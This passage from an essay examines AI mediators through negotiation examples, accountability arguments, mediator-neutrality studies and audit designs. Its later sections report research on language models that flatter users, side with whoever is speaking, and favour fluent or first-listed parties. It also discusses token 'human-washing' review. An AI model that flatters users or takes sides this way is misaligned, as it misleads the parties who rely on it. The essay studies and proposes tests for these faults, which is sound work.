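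A pessimist would answer that the second stage is just another negotiation in which each side has a better fallback. Yang and Nyarko take this objection seriously, citing studies in which a better fallback did not make negotiators more open and may have made them less so. They also cite Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who argued in 2010 that adding a mediator does not by itself give rational parties a reason to disclose anything.

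The example partly supports the pessimist. With both new terms in the contract, any price from 7,200 to 8,000 would leave Ana and Ben at least as well off as their first deal did. At 7,600 each would gain 400. If the mediator can change the price, Ana and Ben still have 800 to bargain over, and Ben has a reason to play down how much he wants the warranty. Keeping the price at 7,500 removes most of that temptation, but it rules out some good trades, such as 200 off the price in return for fast payment, with no warranty. A fixed price also doesn't help if the parties expected the second stage, because Ben might leave the warranty out of the first round on purpose, hoping to get it more cheaply later.

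So disclosure is safer after the first deal, but still risky. How much safer is partly an empirical question, and Yang and Nyarko's most direct evidence comes from auctions.

### What suppliers said before and after an auction

In *Cheap-talk Communication in Procurement* (Onderstal and Yang, 2020), 160 students at a Chinese university played a game in groups of one buyer and three suppliers. The buyer wanted a project built at one of three locations, but only the suppliers knew which location was best for the buyer. The suppliers competed for the job in an auction with a falling price, and the last one left in won it at the price where the final rival dropped out.

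In some groups, the suppliers recommended a location before the auction and the buyer then chose one. In others, the auction came first, and only the winner recommended a location. Suppliers could lie or recommend nothing.

In one version of the game, the best location for the buyer was also the cheapest to build on. Before the auction, however, the suppliers had a reason to keep the buyer from learning which location that was. A supplier's cost was a personal rate multiplied by one at the best location, by two at a location one step away, and by three at two steps. Suppose the two cheapest suppliers have rates of 20 and 30. At the best location, the rival drops out at 30, and the winner, whose cost is 20, makes 10. Two steps away, the rival drops out at 90, the winner's cost is 60, and the profit is 30. A worse location therefore weakens competition by widening the gap between the suppliers'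 costs. Once the auction has fixed the price, the winner wants the cheapest site, which is also the best one for the buyer.

The students behaved accordingly. After the auction, 94.2 percent of winning suppliers recommended the buyer's best location. Only 42.1 percent of bidders asked beforehand did so, and the rest named a worse location or recommended nothing. The recommendations suppliers made before the auction were statistically indistinguishable from random picks. Buyers earned about 218 points a round with advice after the auction and 158 with advice before it.

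Fixing the price made people honest when honesty also saved them money, but the effect disappeared when interests clashed. In a second version, the buyer's best location was the most expensive to build on, and only 27.9 percent of winners recommended it after the auction.

This supports Raiffa's idea most clearly for preferences that the parties share, like the quick closing in the web domain example. Ana and Ben's trade is less clear-cut because their interests conflict on each term and align only when someone combines the two terms. They have to trust the mediator to find a package before they know one exists. Ana also has no more reason than before to mention a worn gearbox.

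### An embellisher and its limits

Horst Eidenmueller's November 2026 working paper, *From Contract Embellisher to Negotiation Machine*, calls a language model that acts as a fiduciary in this way a "contract embellisher". Yang and Nyarko describe it as a short conceptual paper with no experiment. They had already run an experiment in which a model proposed revisions to deals that pairs of strangers had made over a web domain.

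As the name suggests, an embellisher adds to a contract and takes its core as given, which is a weakness if the core is bad. In the version of the story in which Ana doesn't know what vans sell for, she sells hers for 6,500 and ends up 1,700 worse off than if she had sold it elsewhere. Fast payment and a warranty would improve her position by 300, leaving her still 1,400 behind and perhaps more content with the deal than she should be. Telling her the market price before she signed would have helped her far more. But it would have cost Ben about 2,000, so it would not have been a Pareto improvement, and a mediator who owed the parties only joint gains would have had no reason to mention it.

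People outside the negotiation have even less protection. If Ben pays in cash and Ana leaves the sale off her tax return, they can share the saving, and the table would show a gain for both. Susskind's worry about absent parties applies to a better agreement as much as to an ordinary one. The duty to look for joint gains therefore makes most sense as an addition to the duties in the codes. An operator who adopted it would still need to ensure Ana could check the price before agreeing to it.

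### Authority and the veto

Sophie, the divorce mediator who thought that pushing people towards agreement was overstepping, might object to this view altogether. Self-determination covers the content of a deal as well as the decision to sign it, and a mediator's proposal carries extra weight. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger reported in 1991 that people judge terms more favourably when they come from a neutral third party than when they come from the other side. Yang and Nyarko count this as an advantage, because it may offset people's habit of sticking with a deal they have already signed, but it is also a reason for caution. Ana should examine a warranty clause proposed by the mediator as closely as she would have examined one written by Ben.

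A finished draft can also stop people from thinking of other terms. Ana might have offered to introduce Ben to the mechanic who has looked after the van for ten years, which would cost her nothing and could be worth more to him than a warranty. A model can't propose that unless somebody mentions the mechanic, and Ana and Ben may not bother to once they have a tidy list of terms in front of them.

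Defenders of the procedure reply that either side can veto the new deal and keep the first one, and that having a second option gives each side more control. This is a good reply for a post-settlement settlement, where Ana and Ben have already agreed on the main terms. It is weaker for a service like Adri, which makes the first settlement proposal. A party who rejects everything Adri suggests has no earlier agreement to fall back on, and the first proposal may shape all the bargaining that follows.

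A veto also protects people only from terms they understand. If the gearbox is worn and the warranty costs Ana 900 instead of 200, the package leaves her 400 worse off than her first deal, even though she voted for it. The mediator can reduce that risk by asking what she based her estimate on and giving her time to have the van inspected. It can also list her obligations under each term and avoid calling the draft a win for both sides before she has decided whether it is.

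Letting the parties try first is a simple way to partly address the worry about crowding out. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes a version of Raiffa's idea in which the parties pause before carrying out their agreement and ask each other whether they can improve it. A mediator could suggest this and draft terms only if they got stuck. Some people will dislike it. Participants in an early test of negotiation software complained that reopening the deal brought back the discomfort of bargaining, and Ben, who has just spent an hour hiding information from Ana, may prefer to share it privately with a machine.

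## The view that only a human can owe these duties

On the fourth view, Ben should never have a machine as his mediator, even if he finds it easier to confide in one. Its supporters accept that a language model can be useful in mediation and may even keep to the rules, but they deny that it can owe anybody anything. If a human mediator bullies Ana into a bad price, she can complain about a particular person, who may have to explain what happened and could lose work. Software has no licence or income to lose. They conclude that the model should stay an assistant, and that a human who can answer for the result should decide what to do with its output.

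Professional bodies mostly assume that a human mediator will use the AI and remain responsible for the work. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026), written for British mediators, says that "human oversight is critical". Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) offers a sample statement in which the mediator promises the parties to assess AI output independently, and reminds mediators appointed by the centre that its disciplinary rules apply to them. According to UMass Amherst (2026), two bodies specialising in online dispute resolution have jointly advised practitioners that they remain responsible for decisions they make with AI's help.

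None of this advice shows that a model could never mediate alone, but India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, has made that claim. He thinks mediation needs judgment, empathy and an understanding of human behaviour, according to Bar and Bench's *AI can assist mediation but can never replace a human mediator*. Those are abilities, though, and software may acquire them or something that works as well. The argument about accountability is stronger, because even a model that mediated better than any human would have nothing to lose.

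### Who would answer to Ana

Suppose an AI mediator tells Ana that 6,500 is the best price she will get for her van. She signs, and learns the next day that similar vans sell for 8,500. The operator says it instructed the model not to pressure anyone. The developer says it sold a general-purpose model, which the operator should have tested before using it for mediation. Both may be telling the truth, since what the model told Ana depended on its training, its instructions and whatever she and Ben had typed. By the time she complains, the operator may have moved to a newer version that behaves differently.

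Putting a human in charge gives Ana someone to complain about, but it leaves other questions open. Slides for a panel at UNCITRAL (2026) include professional insurance for AI-assisted mediation among the matters that may need clearer rules. They also include the question of whether it is still preparation when a mediator presents an AI's settlement structure without changing it much. A mediator who barely read the structure would be taking responsibility for a judgment that no human made.

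Sophie, the divorce mediator who won't push people towards agreement, told Garcia Ayala and colleagues that she would like an AI to tell people their odds in court. People sometimes overestimate those odds, and she feels unable to tell them so herself. But Sophie would still have chosen the tool and brought its estimate into the mediation. If she doesn't answer for the estimate, she is using the AI to get around her own duty.

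### How mediators use their judgment

Sophie was one of the 21 mediators in that study. The researchers recruited them through public directories, law schools, a local mediation organisation and referrals from earlier interviewees. They stopped recruiting when the interviews produced no new themes. Each interview took about an hour. The mediators had between one and 38 years of experience, with an average of 13.6.

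They described three difficulties. Much of their work is invisible, such as chasing people by phone and controlling their own feelings. They often have to improvise, because real cases go beyond their training, which in the United States is about 40 hours. And they have to steer people they have no power to command.

Improvising can mean breaking rules. "Sometimes I'll break rules if it feels right," said Zara, a workplace mediator, who has done it in front of her boss and thinks it can work out beautifully. Several others accept cases that involve domestic violence or sexual harassment, which is not standard practice. One divorce mediator takes such cases when a client has clearly decided to give up something she might win in court so that she can leave the marriage sooner.

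These stories are good evidence that mediation needs judgment that a rulebook can't supply. They fit less well with the claim that professional rules keep human mediators in line. Also, the mediators themselves judged that their departures from the rules had worked, and the researchers did not interview the people affected.

### Fear and coercion

A mediator who mistakes fear for consent can help one party exploit the other. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts therefore requires family mediators to screen each party separately and confidentially for domestic abuse before asking for consent to mediate. Mediators must also keep watching for signs of abuse afterwards and have specific training in how abuse and coercive control work.

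This would be hard for a model that sees only text. Slaw's *AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a column for Canadian lawyers, points out that some of the most important information in mediation is in tone, hesitation and fatigue. If a woman takes ten minutes to type "fine" because her husband is standing behind her, the model receives only the word and the time she took to reply.

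Voice and video would help an AI mediator screen for violence between partners, but perhaps not enough. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined an agent that uses them this way. An experienced abuser may seem calm and reasonable while a traumatised victim seems hostile or incoherent, so the agent could flag the wrong person. The researchers note that some existing screening tools catch as few as 30 percent of cases. Even a correct alarm could harm the victim if it automatically ended the mediation, because she might lose the quick way out she had chosen.

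Nobody has built this agent, so its failures are predictions. Humans miss abuse too. Ivy, another of the interviewees, thought a half-hour session had gone well until the husband wrote to tell her that his wife was verbally abusive. "I wouldn't have noticed that unless he shared it with me," she said. The researchers doubt that people would trust an AI agent enough to disclose something like this. A fairer test would give trained mediators and a model the same recorded interviews with couples whose histories were known, and count the cases of abuse each missed. Until a model does well on such a test, the case for having a human do the screening is strong for divorces and much weaker for sales like Ana's.

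### Whose values the software puts first

In one case from the interviews, a school asked Caleb to calm a conflict between Central American and Armenian students. He brought in a junior mediator, Jose, who shared a background with the Central American group. Jose chatted with them in Spanish slang and then began to scold them, and the Armenian students withdrew. Caleb cared most about impartiality, while Jose cared most about rapport.

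The researchers imagined giving the pair an agent that would hold them to a plan agreed in advance. It would have flagged the slang as a breach of neutrality, although some informal talk may have been necessary to win the students' trust. Someone has to decide whether the agent puts first the values of the lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the host institution or the paying client, and any choice will go against at least one of them. Garcia Ayala and colleagues call this the "prioritization challenge."

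Financial incentives may determine the order without anyone discussing it. If an agent's maker grades it on mediators' satisfaction, it may learn to agree with mediators. If it earns a fee for each agreement, it may hurry cases along, which favours whichever party can decide fastest. Ben, with a lawyer beside him, can answer an offer in five minutes, while Ana may need a weekend to look at other vans.

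Human mediators have conflicts like these too, since they also have paying clients and want more work. All the agents in the study were assistants to a human, so keeping AI in an assisting role doesn't avoid the problem. An assistant that decides what to flag already exercises some of the mediator's judgment. The researchers suggest giving it narrower jobs, such as searching a session for evidence of coercion when the mediator asks. Limiting the assistant in this way is a more defensible version of the human-only view than a general promise to keep a human involved.

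### Disputes that get no mediator

Requiring a human mediator leaves some people with no mediator at all. Tan (2024) observes that parties typically use an intermediary only when the dispute is worth more than the intermediary costs, and that some areas may have too few trained people. If a human mediator charged Ana and Ben 1,200, the fee would take two-fifths of their 3,000 surplus. Hiring that mediator would make no sense in a dispute over a 400 repair bill.

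Going to court instead can be slow. Daniel Chen, in *The Impact of Online Dispute Resolution on Judicial Outcomes in India*, notes that large backlogs routinely delay justice in developing countries, and that these delays particularly harm poor and marginalised people. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) call AI an "unprecedented opportunity" to make mediation cheaper and widen access to justice, if people use it with safeguards.

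For the repair bill, then, the alternative to an AI mediator is probably no mediator. This is a strong argument for allowing AI mediation where no human service exists, but not for replacing one that does. Sullivan and colleagues worry about a two-tier system, in which people with money get a human and everyone else gets a standardised AI process. A court that closed a free human programme to save money would create such a system. Having a mediator also isn't always better than having none. A tenant whom a chatbot persuades to leave her flat might have done better in front of a judge. Experiments can help answer the separate question of whether AI mediators get people better or worse results than humans do.

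### How much discipline human mediators face

The accountability argument assumes that a party wronged by a human mediator has some recourse, but in practice she usually has little. Schulz (2023), in *Mediator Liability 23 Years Later*, looked for every lawsuit against a mediator in Canada, the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand or South Africa, and found no successful negligence claim. The most common complaint was that the mediator had coerced a party into settling.

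Schulz gives several reasons. Many mediators have legal immunity, especially in the United States. Confidentiality rules keep what they said out of evidence. No court in the six countries has defined the standard of care a mediator must meet, and a party who agreed to a settlement will struggle to prove that the mediator caused the loss. In one California case, a plaintiff without a lawyer alleged that the mediator, a retired judge, had called the other side's offer a gift and threatened to tell the court who had refused to settle. The court gave the mediator absolute immunity. Judges do sometimes cancel a settlement after a mediator has behaved badly, which can help the party but does not penalize the mediator.

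Professional complaints are an easier route, though few people seem to get far with them. Britain's Family Mediation Standards Board considered nine complaints in the year to February 2025 and accepted five, according to its *Annual Complaints Report* (2025). People often alleged bias, but the board seldom upheld the allegation, and many complaints reached its panels with very little evidence. The usual penalty was more training. Resolution Systems Institute's *Mediator Ethical Breaches* reports that people in Florida filed 77 complaints against mediators between 2000 and 2009, and that only four went to a formal hearing.

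Small numbers like these could mean that most mediators behave well, or that most unhappy parties never complain. Discipline can still be useful when it is rare. The Florida research suggests that settling complaints early gave mediators a chance to learn from their mistakes. In the Florida Supreme Court's *In Re* (2016), a committee asked the court to approve new disciplinary rules, partly because the old ones could not handle a growing number of more complex grievances. Still, the threat to a human mediator's livelihood is much too weak to support the fourth view.

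### Putting the duties on the operator

Weak discipline for human mediators doesn't justify having none for software, but it is a reason to compare what each kind of discipline can achieve. More training improves only the mediator who receives it, while a correction to a model applies to every later case, just as the fault affected the earlier ones. An operator can also withdraw a model altogether. Deterrence is the only purpose of discipline that requires someone with something to lose, and the operator can lose money and its reputation.

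Mediation bodies already have a pattern for this. According to HSF Kramer's *Civil Mediation Council consults on draft code of professional practice for mediators*, the British draft has one part for individual mediators and another for the organisations that provide mediation. An operator could go further and accept responsibility to the parties for everything its model tells them, then recover any compensation it pays from the developer if the developer was at fault. Ana would have one company to pursue and wouldn't need to work out whether the training or the instructions had caused the bad advice.

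She would also need proof. An operator can keep the full conversation and a note of which model version produced it, whereas a caucus with a human mediator may leave no record. Confidentiality rules could still keep that record out of court, and it is unclear whether legal privilege covers a non-human mediator. One conversation may also not be enough, because a model's slight lean towards buyers might show only across hundreds of sales. The operator would have to look for that lean and let somebody independent look too. The legal scholar Michael Moffitt, whom Schulz quotes, argued that a party who stays in a mediation has signalled that the mediator's conduct was acceptable, unless, for example, she could not have perceived the negligence at the time. A lean that no single conversation reveals fits that exception well.

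Duties like these meet most of the accountability argument, which shows that some person or company must answer to the parties, but not that a human must run every session. The operator still can't offer Ana a person who was there, noticed her hesitate and can tell her why they carried on. She may not care about that in a negotiation over a van, but many parents would in a custody dispute.

### Being accepted and deserving trust

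In *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, Park (2025) ran a web experiment with 1,000 participants to test whether people accept an AI mediator in court-connected mediation. Park varied whether a chatbot ran the process and whether an AI wrote the settlement proposal. Participants were sceptical at first, but much less so after they had gone through the process and read the proposal. They often rated the AI's proposals as fairer and more accurate than those written by humans.

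Neither use of AI significantly changed how willing people were to accept the proposal or how satisfied they were with the mediation. This is some evidence that parties will not reject a machine on principle, although less is at stake in an online experiment than in a real eviction. A general explanation of how the system worked raised acceptance when a chatbot mediated, but an explanation specific to the case backfired when a human had written the proposal.

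Research on courts has found more resistance. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People thought a decision by an algorithm alone was less fair than one by a human. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, the gap disappeared overall but only narrowed among Black liberals. Hermstrüwer (2026), describing the design for a talk in Hong Kong, said that some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one. The brief review was enough to close the gap.

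The gap is probably not the same size in mediation. Unlike the people in those cases, Ana can refuse an offer, which may be why Park's participants were so relaxed. The reasons for the gap may also differ. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, an earlier study by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, linked the gap more to beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than to doubts about whether people could have their say. Mediation often has no correct answer, and much of its purpose is to let people have their say.

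The finding about brief reviews is more likely to carry over to mediation, where the parties can't see how carefully a human checked a draft either. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for token oversight that makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. A provider could have one mediator approve 60 AI-drafted settlements in an afternoon, and the parties might feel as reassured as if that person had spent an hour on each.

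People's acceptance of a mediator can't show that the mediator deserves trust. Park's participants reported what they thought of a process, and they might rate a confident, courteous mediator highly even if that mediator missed every sign of coercion. An operator could test whether the human reviewer protects anyone by adding drafts with known faults to the review queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. The faults could include a price far below the market or a term one party never agreed to.

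## Whether a mediator can be neutral, and how to test one

A reviewer who reads only the finished draft can catch a price far below the market, but can't tell how the parties got there. The mediator may have spent an hour on one idea and changed the subject whenever somebody raised another. The parties may not notice this either, so the best evidence on whether mediators steer negotiations comes from recordings.

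### Thirteen minutes about two houses

Greatbatch and Dingwall (1989), in *Selective Facilitation*, used tapes of 45 sessions from a British divorce mediation service, covering 15 cases and three mediators. They preferred tapes to interviews because people tend to make themselves look good when they describe a session afterwards, and mediators also have a service to sell. The article follows about 13 minutes of one session almost line by line.

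Paul and Hazel had two children under five. Hazel was living with the children in the family home, and Paul was staying with his sister. The couple had agreed on custody, visits and child support with little help from the mediator, but they still had to settle the property. They owned a second house, in a place the researchers call Britvale, and rented it out. Paul wanted to sell both houses so that each of them could buy somewhere new. Hazel wanted to stay where she was.

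When Hazel mentioned the second house, the mediator asked Paul whether he could live in Britvale, when she could have asked how his plan would work. He said it had tenants who would be difficult to move. She asked whether he was sure he couldn't get it back if he needed it as his home, and he conceded that a court might evict them on that ground. She then asked whether he would like to live there. He said he would like it empty so he could get a capital sum out of it.

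The mediator stopped assuming Paul would live there and asked whether one house each would count as an equal division. Paul pointed out that the family home was worth much more. She replied that Hazel's father had paid off the mortgage, which might entitle Hazel to a larger share. Hazel declined to make that argument herself, but the mediator still called the split a "possible division". When Paul objected that emptying Britvale could take up to a year, she answered that selling would take that long too.

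Then she suggested leaving the houses aside and starting the child support. Paul said he couldn't afford it, and that the arrangement would affect his children's lives. She told him he was not proposing to take their home away. He could only agree or sound like a bad father, and he more or less agreed. She asked Hazel, but not Paul, whether she would try the plan, and offered to write a summary for both lawyers. When Paul said again that he had nowhere of his own to live, she recommended Britvale a second time and said she would not be suggesting another meeting. She had never asked him how a sale of both houses might work.

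Greatbatch and Dingwall call this selective facilitation. The mediator steers by creating more opportunities to discuss one option than another, and seldom has to say which is better. Greatbatch and Dingwall distinguish this from ordinary chairing, such as keeping people on the topic or deciding when to stop, which need not favour any result. Offering to write a summary is normally chairing, but here it became steering because the offer came after Hazel had accepted the plan and before Paul had.

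If Paul had complained about any one remark, the mediator could also have said that she was only suggesting a possibility or checking what he meant. The pattern is visible only across the whole conversation, and partly in what she left out. Hazel had said that the Britvale rent paid for insurance policies, which made selling the house awkward. Paul's moving in, the option the mediator favoured, would have ended the rent too, but she never raised that objection.

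The researchers do not accuse her of misconduct or claim that Paul would have got his sale from somebody else. Her steering helped Hazel, who would normally count as the weaker party, and arguably the children. Stephen, the mediator who worked on a husband until the terms seemed fair, might therefore have done the same. The researchers say the pattern recurs in their tapes, but they can't tell from three mediators at one service how common it is elsewhere.

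The mediator was clearly not neutral, because she preferred one outcome. It is less clear whether she broke the professional codes' requirement to be impartial, and thirteen minutes of tape is not enough to tell. She may have been favouring Hazel, or whatever kept two small children in their home. In the second case, she would have pressed Hazel just as hard if Paul had been the one living with them.

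### Who tells the story first

A mediator can also give one side an advantage before anyone has proposed anything. *Practice and Paradox* (Cobb and Rifkin, 1991) drew on more than 30 recorded sessions from community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts and interviews with 15 mediators. In 24 of 30 cases, the second party to speak simply refuted or denied the first party's story.

The explanation summarized in *Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) is that the first speaker sets the moral terms of the hearing. If Ana begins with how Ben wasted her week, Ben's story becomes a defence against that charge. The mediator then asks about the issues Ana raised, without meaning to help her. This is plausible, but the figure of 24 in 30 is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the person who brought the complaint may often speak first, and somebody accused of keeping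 another person's money will deny it whenever they speak.

Garcia and her co-authors (a different group from Garcia Ayala's) were videotaping 30 mediations for another purpose when a party accused the mediator of bias during a hearing, which people very rarely do. In that case, Sheila said she had lent Doreen $250 and a CD player and got neither back. Doreen denied having either.

Sheila fidgeted, avoided eye contact and spoke in a flat voice, while Doreen was calm and fluent. The mediator seems to have concluded that Sheila needed help. The mediator began by asking Sheila what had been going on, but invited Doreen to "respond" and to tell what happened "as she sees it". Her questions helped Sheila tell her story and cast doubt on Doreen's. Before moving on, she asked Sheila twice whether she wanted to add anything, and asked Doreen whether she had anything *new*. She told Sheila it must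 all be frustrating. When Doreen described the strain of five children, three grandchildren and Sheila's problems, the mediator told her not to repeat herself.

Doreen eventually asked the mediator why she thought Sheila was under so much stress and Doreen wasn't. The mediator said she was on neither side, started to argue, and then ended the hearing. She was experienced, and said nobody had accused her of taking sides before. Garcia and colleagues trace what made Doreen think the mediator was biased, without trying to decide whether she was. Most of it was standard technique that the mediator had used on only one party. They suggest telling both parties at the start that one may get more help than the other, and letting each make a brief statement before either gives a longer account.

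An operator could easily script some of this, for example by having the model ask both parties the same opening question and avoid phrases such as "so you're saying". But a mediator need not treat both parties identically, since Sheila may well have needed more questions than Doreen to get her story out. Favouritism is also harder for the parties to notice in private chats. On a service like Adri, where each party has a separate intake conversation, Doreen would never have heard the sympathetic remarks to Sheila, so she would have had nothing to complain about even if the mediator was favouring Sheila.

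### When a biased mediator is easier to believe

Some scholars of international mediation doubt that mediators need to be neutral. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that neutrality is a handicap in the common task of persuading one side that it should give ground because the other won't.

In 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to get Argentina to withdraw from the Falkland Islands by warning its rulers that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. General Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999, Russia, which had been closer to Serbia than to NATO, told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. (Kydd notes that another scholar disputes both Russia's loyalty to Milosevic by then and the importance of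 the invasion threat.)

On this argument, even a neutral peacemaker has Haig's problem. Suppose Ana can hold out for 8,500 or drop to 7,000. She is sure Ben would pay 7,000 but doesn't know whether he would pay 8,500. The mediator has a private impression of Ben, and Ana will act on the mediator's advice if she believes it.

| Mediator's estimate that Ben would pay 8,500 | Ana's expected gain if she holds out | Ana's gain if she drops to 7,000 | Chance of a sale if she holds out | Chance of a sale if she drops |
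|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 100% |
| 20% | 500 | 1,000 | 20% | 100% |

A mediator who wants only a sale will tell Ana to drop in both cases, because that makes the sale certain. She can work this out, so she learns nothing from the advice. A mediator who also wants her to do well would advise holding out when the estimate is 80 percent and dropping when it is 20 percent. If that mediator says "drop", she learns something about Ben.

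We can calculate how much bias this takes. Suppose a failed sale is as bad for the mediator as losing 1,000, and the mediator gives a weight *b* to each unit of Ana's gain. When the estimate is 80 percent, honest advice is worth 2,000*b* − 200 to the mediator, and a false warning is worth 1,000*b*. The mediator does better by being honest only if *b* is greater than 0.2, so a neutral mediator, with *b* at zero, does better by lying. Kydd's more general model, in which the other side's costs of fighting can take any value within a range, also requires a minimum bias above zero. It has a maximum as well, because a mediator who cared about the price much more than Ana did might tell her to hold out when she would prefer to settle.

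Kydd limits the scope of this result, since mediators also make proposals, calm people down and set agendas. He also assumes that the mediator has learned something about Ben from sources other than Ben. If the mediator only passed on what Ben said, Ben would bluff to the mediator as he would to Ana. Stulberg's objection also applies, since Ben will tell very little to a mediator who is on Ana's side. Kydd partly accepts this, observing that good mediators are rare because those closest to one side usually know least about the other.

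Bias is much less useful when the mediator's task is to convince each side that the other can be trusted. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a mediator who is biased toward one side fails at this, as does one who cares only about cooperation. In a single encounter, the parties believe a mediator who has a moderate view of the issue and isn't too averse to conflict. A mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty can be believed despite limited bias or indifference.

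Neither model gives an operator a good reason to build a mediator that favours Ana. They give a strong reason not to build one that aims only for a settlement, because Ana would be right to ignore it whenever it said Ben would go no higher. An operator can also build a reputation in a way Haig could not, because the same AI model may handle thousands of cases and an outsider could check how often its warnings turned out to be true.

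### What language models do with two sides

Hale and Gratch, who built the mediator for the basketball jersey dispute, warn that bias in a model's training data threatens its neutrality, and that a model may take an overly Western view of a dispute between people from different cultures. They raise these as concerns rather than measured effects. Most of the measurements come from models that judge, grade or give advice, so they are only analogies for mediation, some closer than others.

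The closest test is a set of mock appeals in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). It used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty AI judges, a mix of 2025 models and settings, then read the facts with one argument from each side and picked a winner. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so if a judge ignored the quality of the advocacy, each advocate would have won half the time.

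Every judge favored the stronger advocates, who typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest about 67 percent of the time when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge and about 90 percent when DeepSeek's chat model was. In another version, the advocates received a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped the weaker ones catch up, but the gaps generally changed little. This suggests that presentation counted as well as content. Reversing the order of the parties also changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials.

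Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose hard cases, so these rates are probably higher than in an ordinary dispute. Judges are also supposed to respond to good arguments, and a mediator doesn't pick a winner. But a model that proposes terms must still weigh what Ana typed on her phone against what Ben's lawyer drafted. The human mediator in the videotaped hearing gave extra help to the less fluent party, whereas a language model may well favor the more fluent one.

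The evidence on order is mixed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 models as graders of pairs of written answers. On average, the models gave the same verdict in only 64.8 percent of comparisons after the two answers swapped places. In both orders, they picked whichever answer came first 15 percent of the time and whichever came second 4.2 percent of the time. They also chose the longer answer somewhat more often than humans did, which could put Ana at a disadvantage if she wrote four lines and Ben's lawyer wrote four pages.

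*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found a much smaller effect. Listing an option first raised its chances of being chosen by about two percentage points, and in 83 percent of question-model pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 attempts. But GPT-5 mini shifted by 23 points on yes-or-no questions. An operator therefore can't infer much from the average model and has to test its own model with the prompts it uses.

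### Agreeing with whoever is speaking

Language models also tend to side with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the human consensus was that the writer was at fault, models affirmed the writer's behaviour 42 percent of the time on average, ranging from 18 to 65 percent. Neither prompting nor further training easily removed some forms of sycophancy. One likely source is the human preference data that developers use to train models, which *ELEPHANT* found to reward sycophancy.

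A harder version of the test gives the model the same conflict twice, once from each person's side. A model that tells both people they were right has contradicted itself, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out. *FIGS* (2026) proposes a different way to measure sycophancy, but it also treats this paired test as a more direct measure of siding with the user than scores for a single reply, where warmth can be mistaken for agreement.

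If Ana and Ben each have a private chat with the model, and it tells each of them that their position sounds reasonable, it has treated them alike but made both more confident just before they need to compromise. The problem is worse when the model talks mainly to one side. If a landlord's staff use the system every day and a tenant uses it once, the model may receive far more of the landlord's account than the tenant's.

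Letting a party speak can even hurt them. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used models as simulated jurors and compared their verdicts with and without a statement from the defendant. It reports that more models became harsher after reading the statement than became more lenient. Some simulated jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt. A juror's job is very different from a mediator's, but apologies are common in mediation, and a model that quietly judged people more harshly for apologizing would penalize them for something mediators often encourage.

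None of these experiments changed a party's gender, dialect or nationality. An operator would have to test for itself whether an AI mediator would offer Ana a different price if her name were Aisha or if she wrote in a regional dialect.

### The swap test

A swap test can answer questions like that by rerunning the mediator on the same case with one irrelevant feature of the parties exchanged, to see whether its output changes. The simplest version swaps the order of their accounts without changing Ana's limit of 6,000, Ben's limit of 9,000, or any word they wrote.

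| Account the model reads first | Proposed price | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Ana's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 7,800 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Ben's | 7,200 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 40% |

Nothing about the van or the parties explains the difference of 600. But models often respond differently to the same prompt, so one pair of runs could differ by chance. Suppose the operator runs the case 20 times in each order, and the proposals within each order have a standard deviation of 300. The standard error of the gap between the two averages is 300 × √(2/20), or about 95. Chance would rarely produce a gap larger than about 190, so a gap of 600 would almost certainly not be due to chance.

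The average of all 40 runs would be 7,500, an equal split of the surplus, so an operator who looked only at that figure would think the model was balanced and miss the effect of order. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark that has models judge research ideas in pairs, avoids this problem by judging every pair in both orders and reporting separately the pairs without a stable winner. It also counts each pair as one observation, since counting both orders would make the sample look twice as large as it is. An operator with 300 past cases could do the same and report how many proposals changed with the order.

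The harm from an order effect depends on who usually goes first. If a coin toss determines the order, sellers as a group lose nothing, although Ana's price still depends on the toss. If the party who files the case always goes first, the effect accumulates. A landlord who filed 200 cases a year and gained 300 in each would collect 60,000 a year from tenants just for going first.

The operator also has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), in which models debate whether a news story is false, tested its system by swapping the speaking order and the labels of the two sides on 200 stories. It counted a change of up to five points on a 35-point scale as strong consistency. A seventh of the scale may be tolerable for scoring news, but a seventh of Ana and Ben's surplus is about 430, which is probably too much to leave to chance. When the results from the two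 orders differ by more than the limit, the operator can average the prices or, for terms that can't be averaged, ask a human to decide what to propose.

Features other than order are harder to exchange cleanly:

| Feature to exchange | What has to stay the same | Why that is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Names that suggest gender or nationality | Facts, limits and tone | A name may also suggest age or class |
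| Dialect | Facts and demands | A rewritten sentence can change its meaning |
| A lawyer's prose and a layperson's | Facts and arguments | Lawyers add arguments as well as polish |

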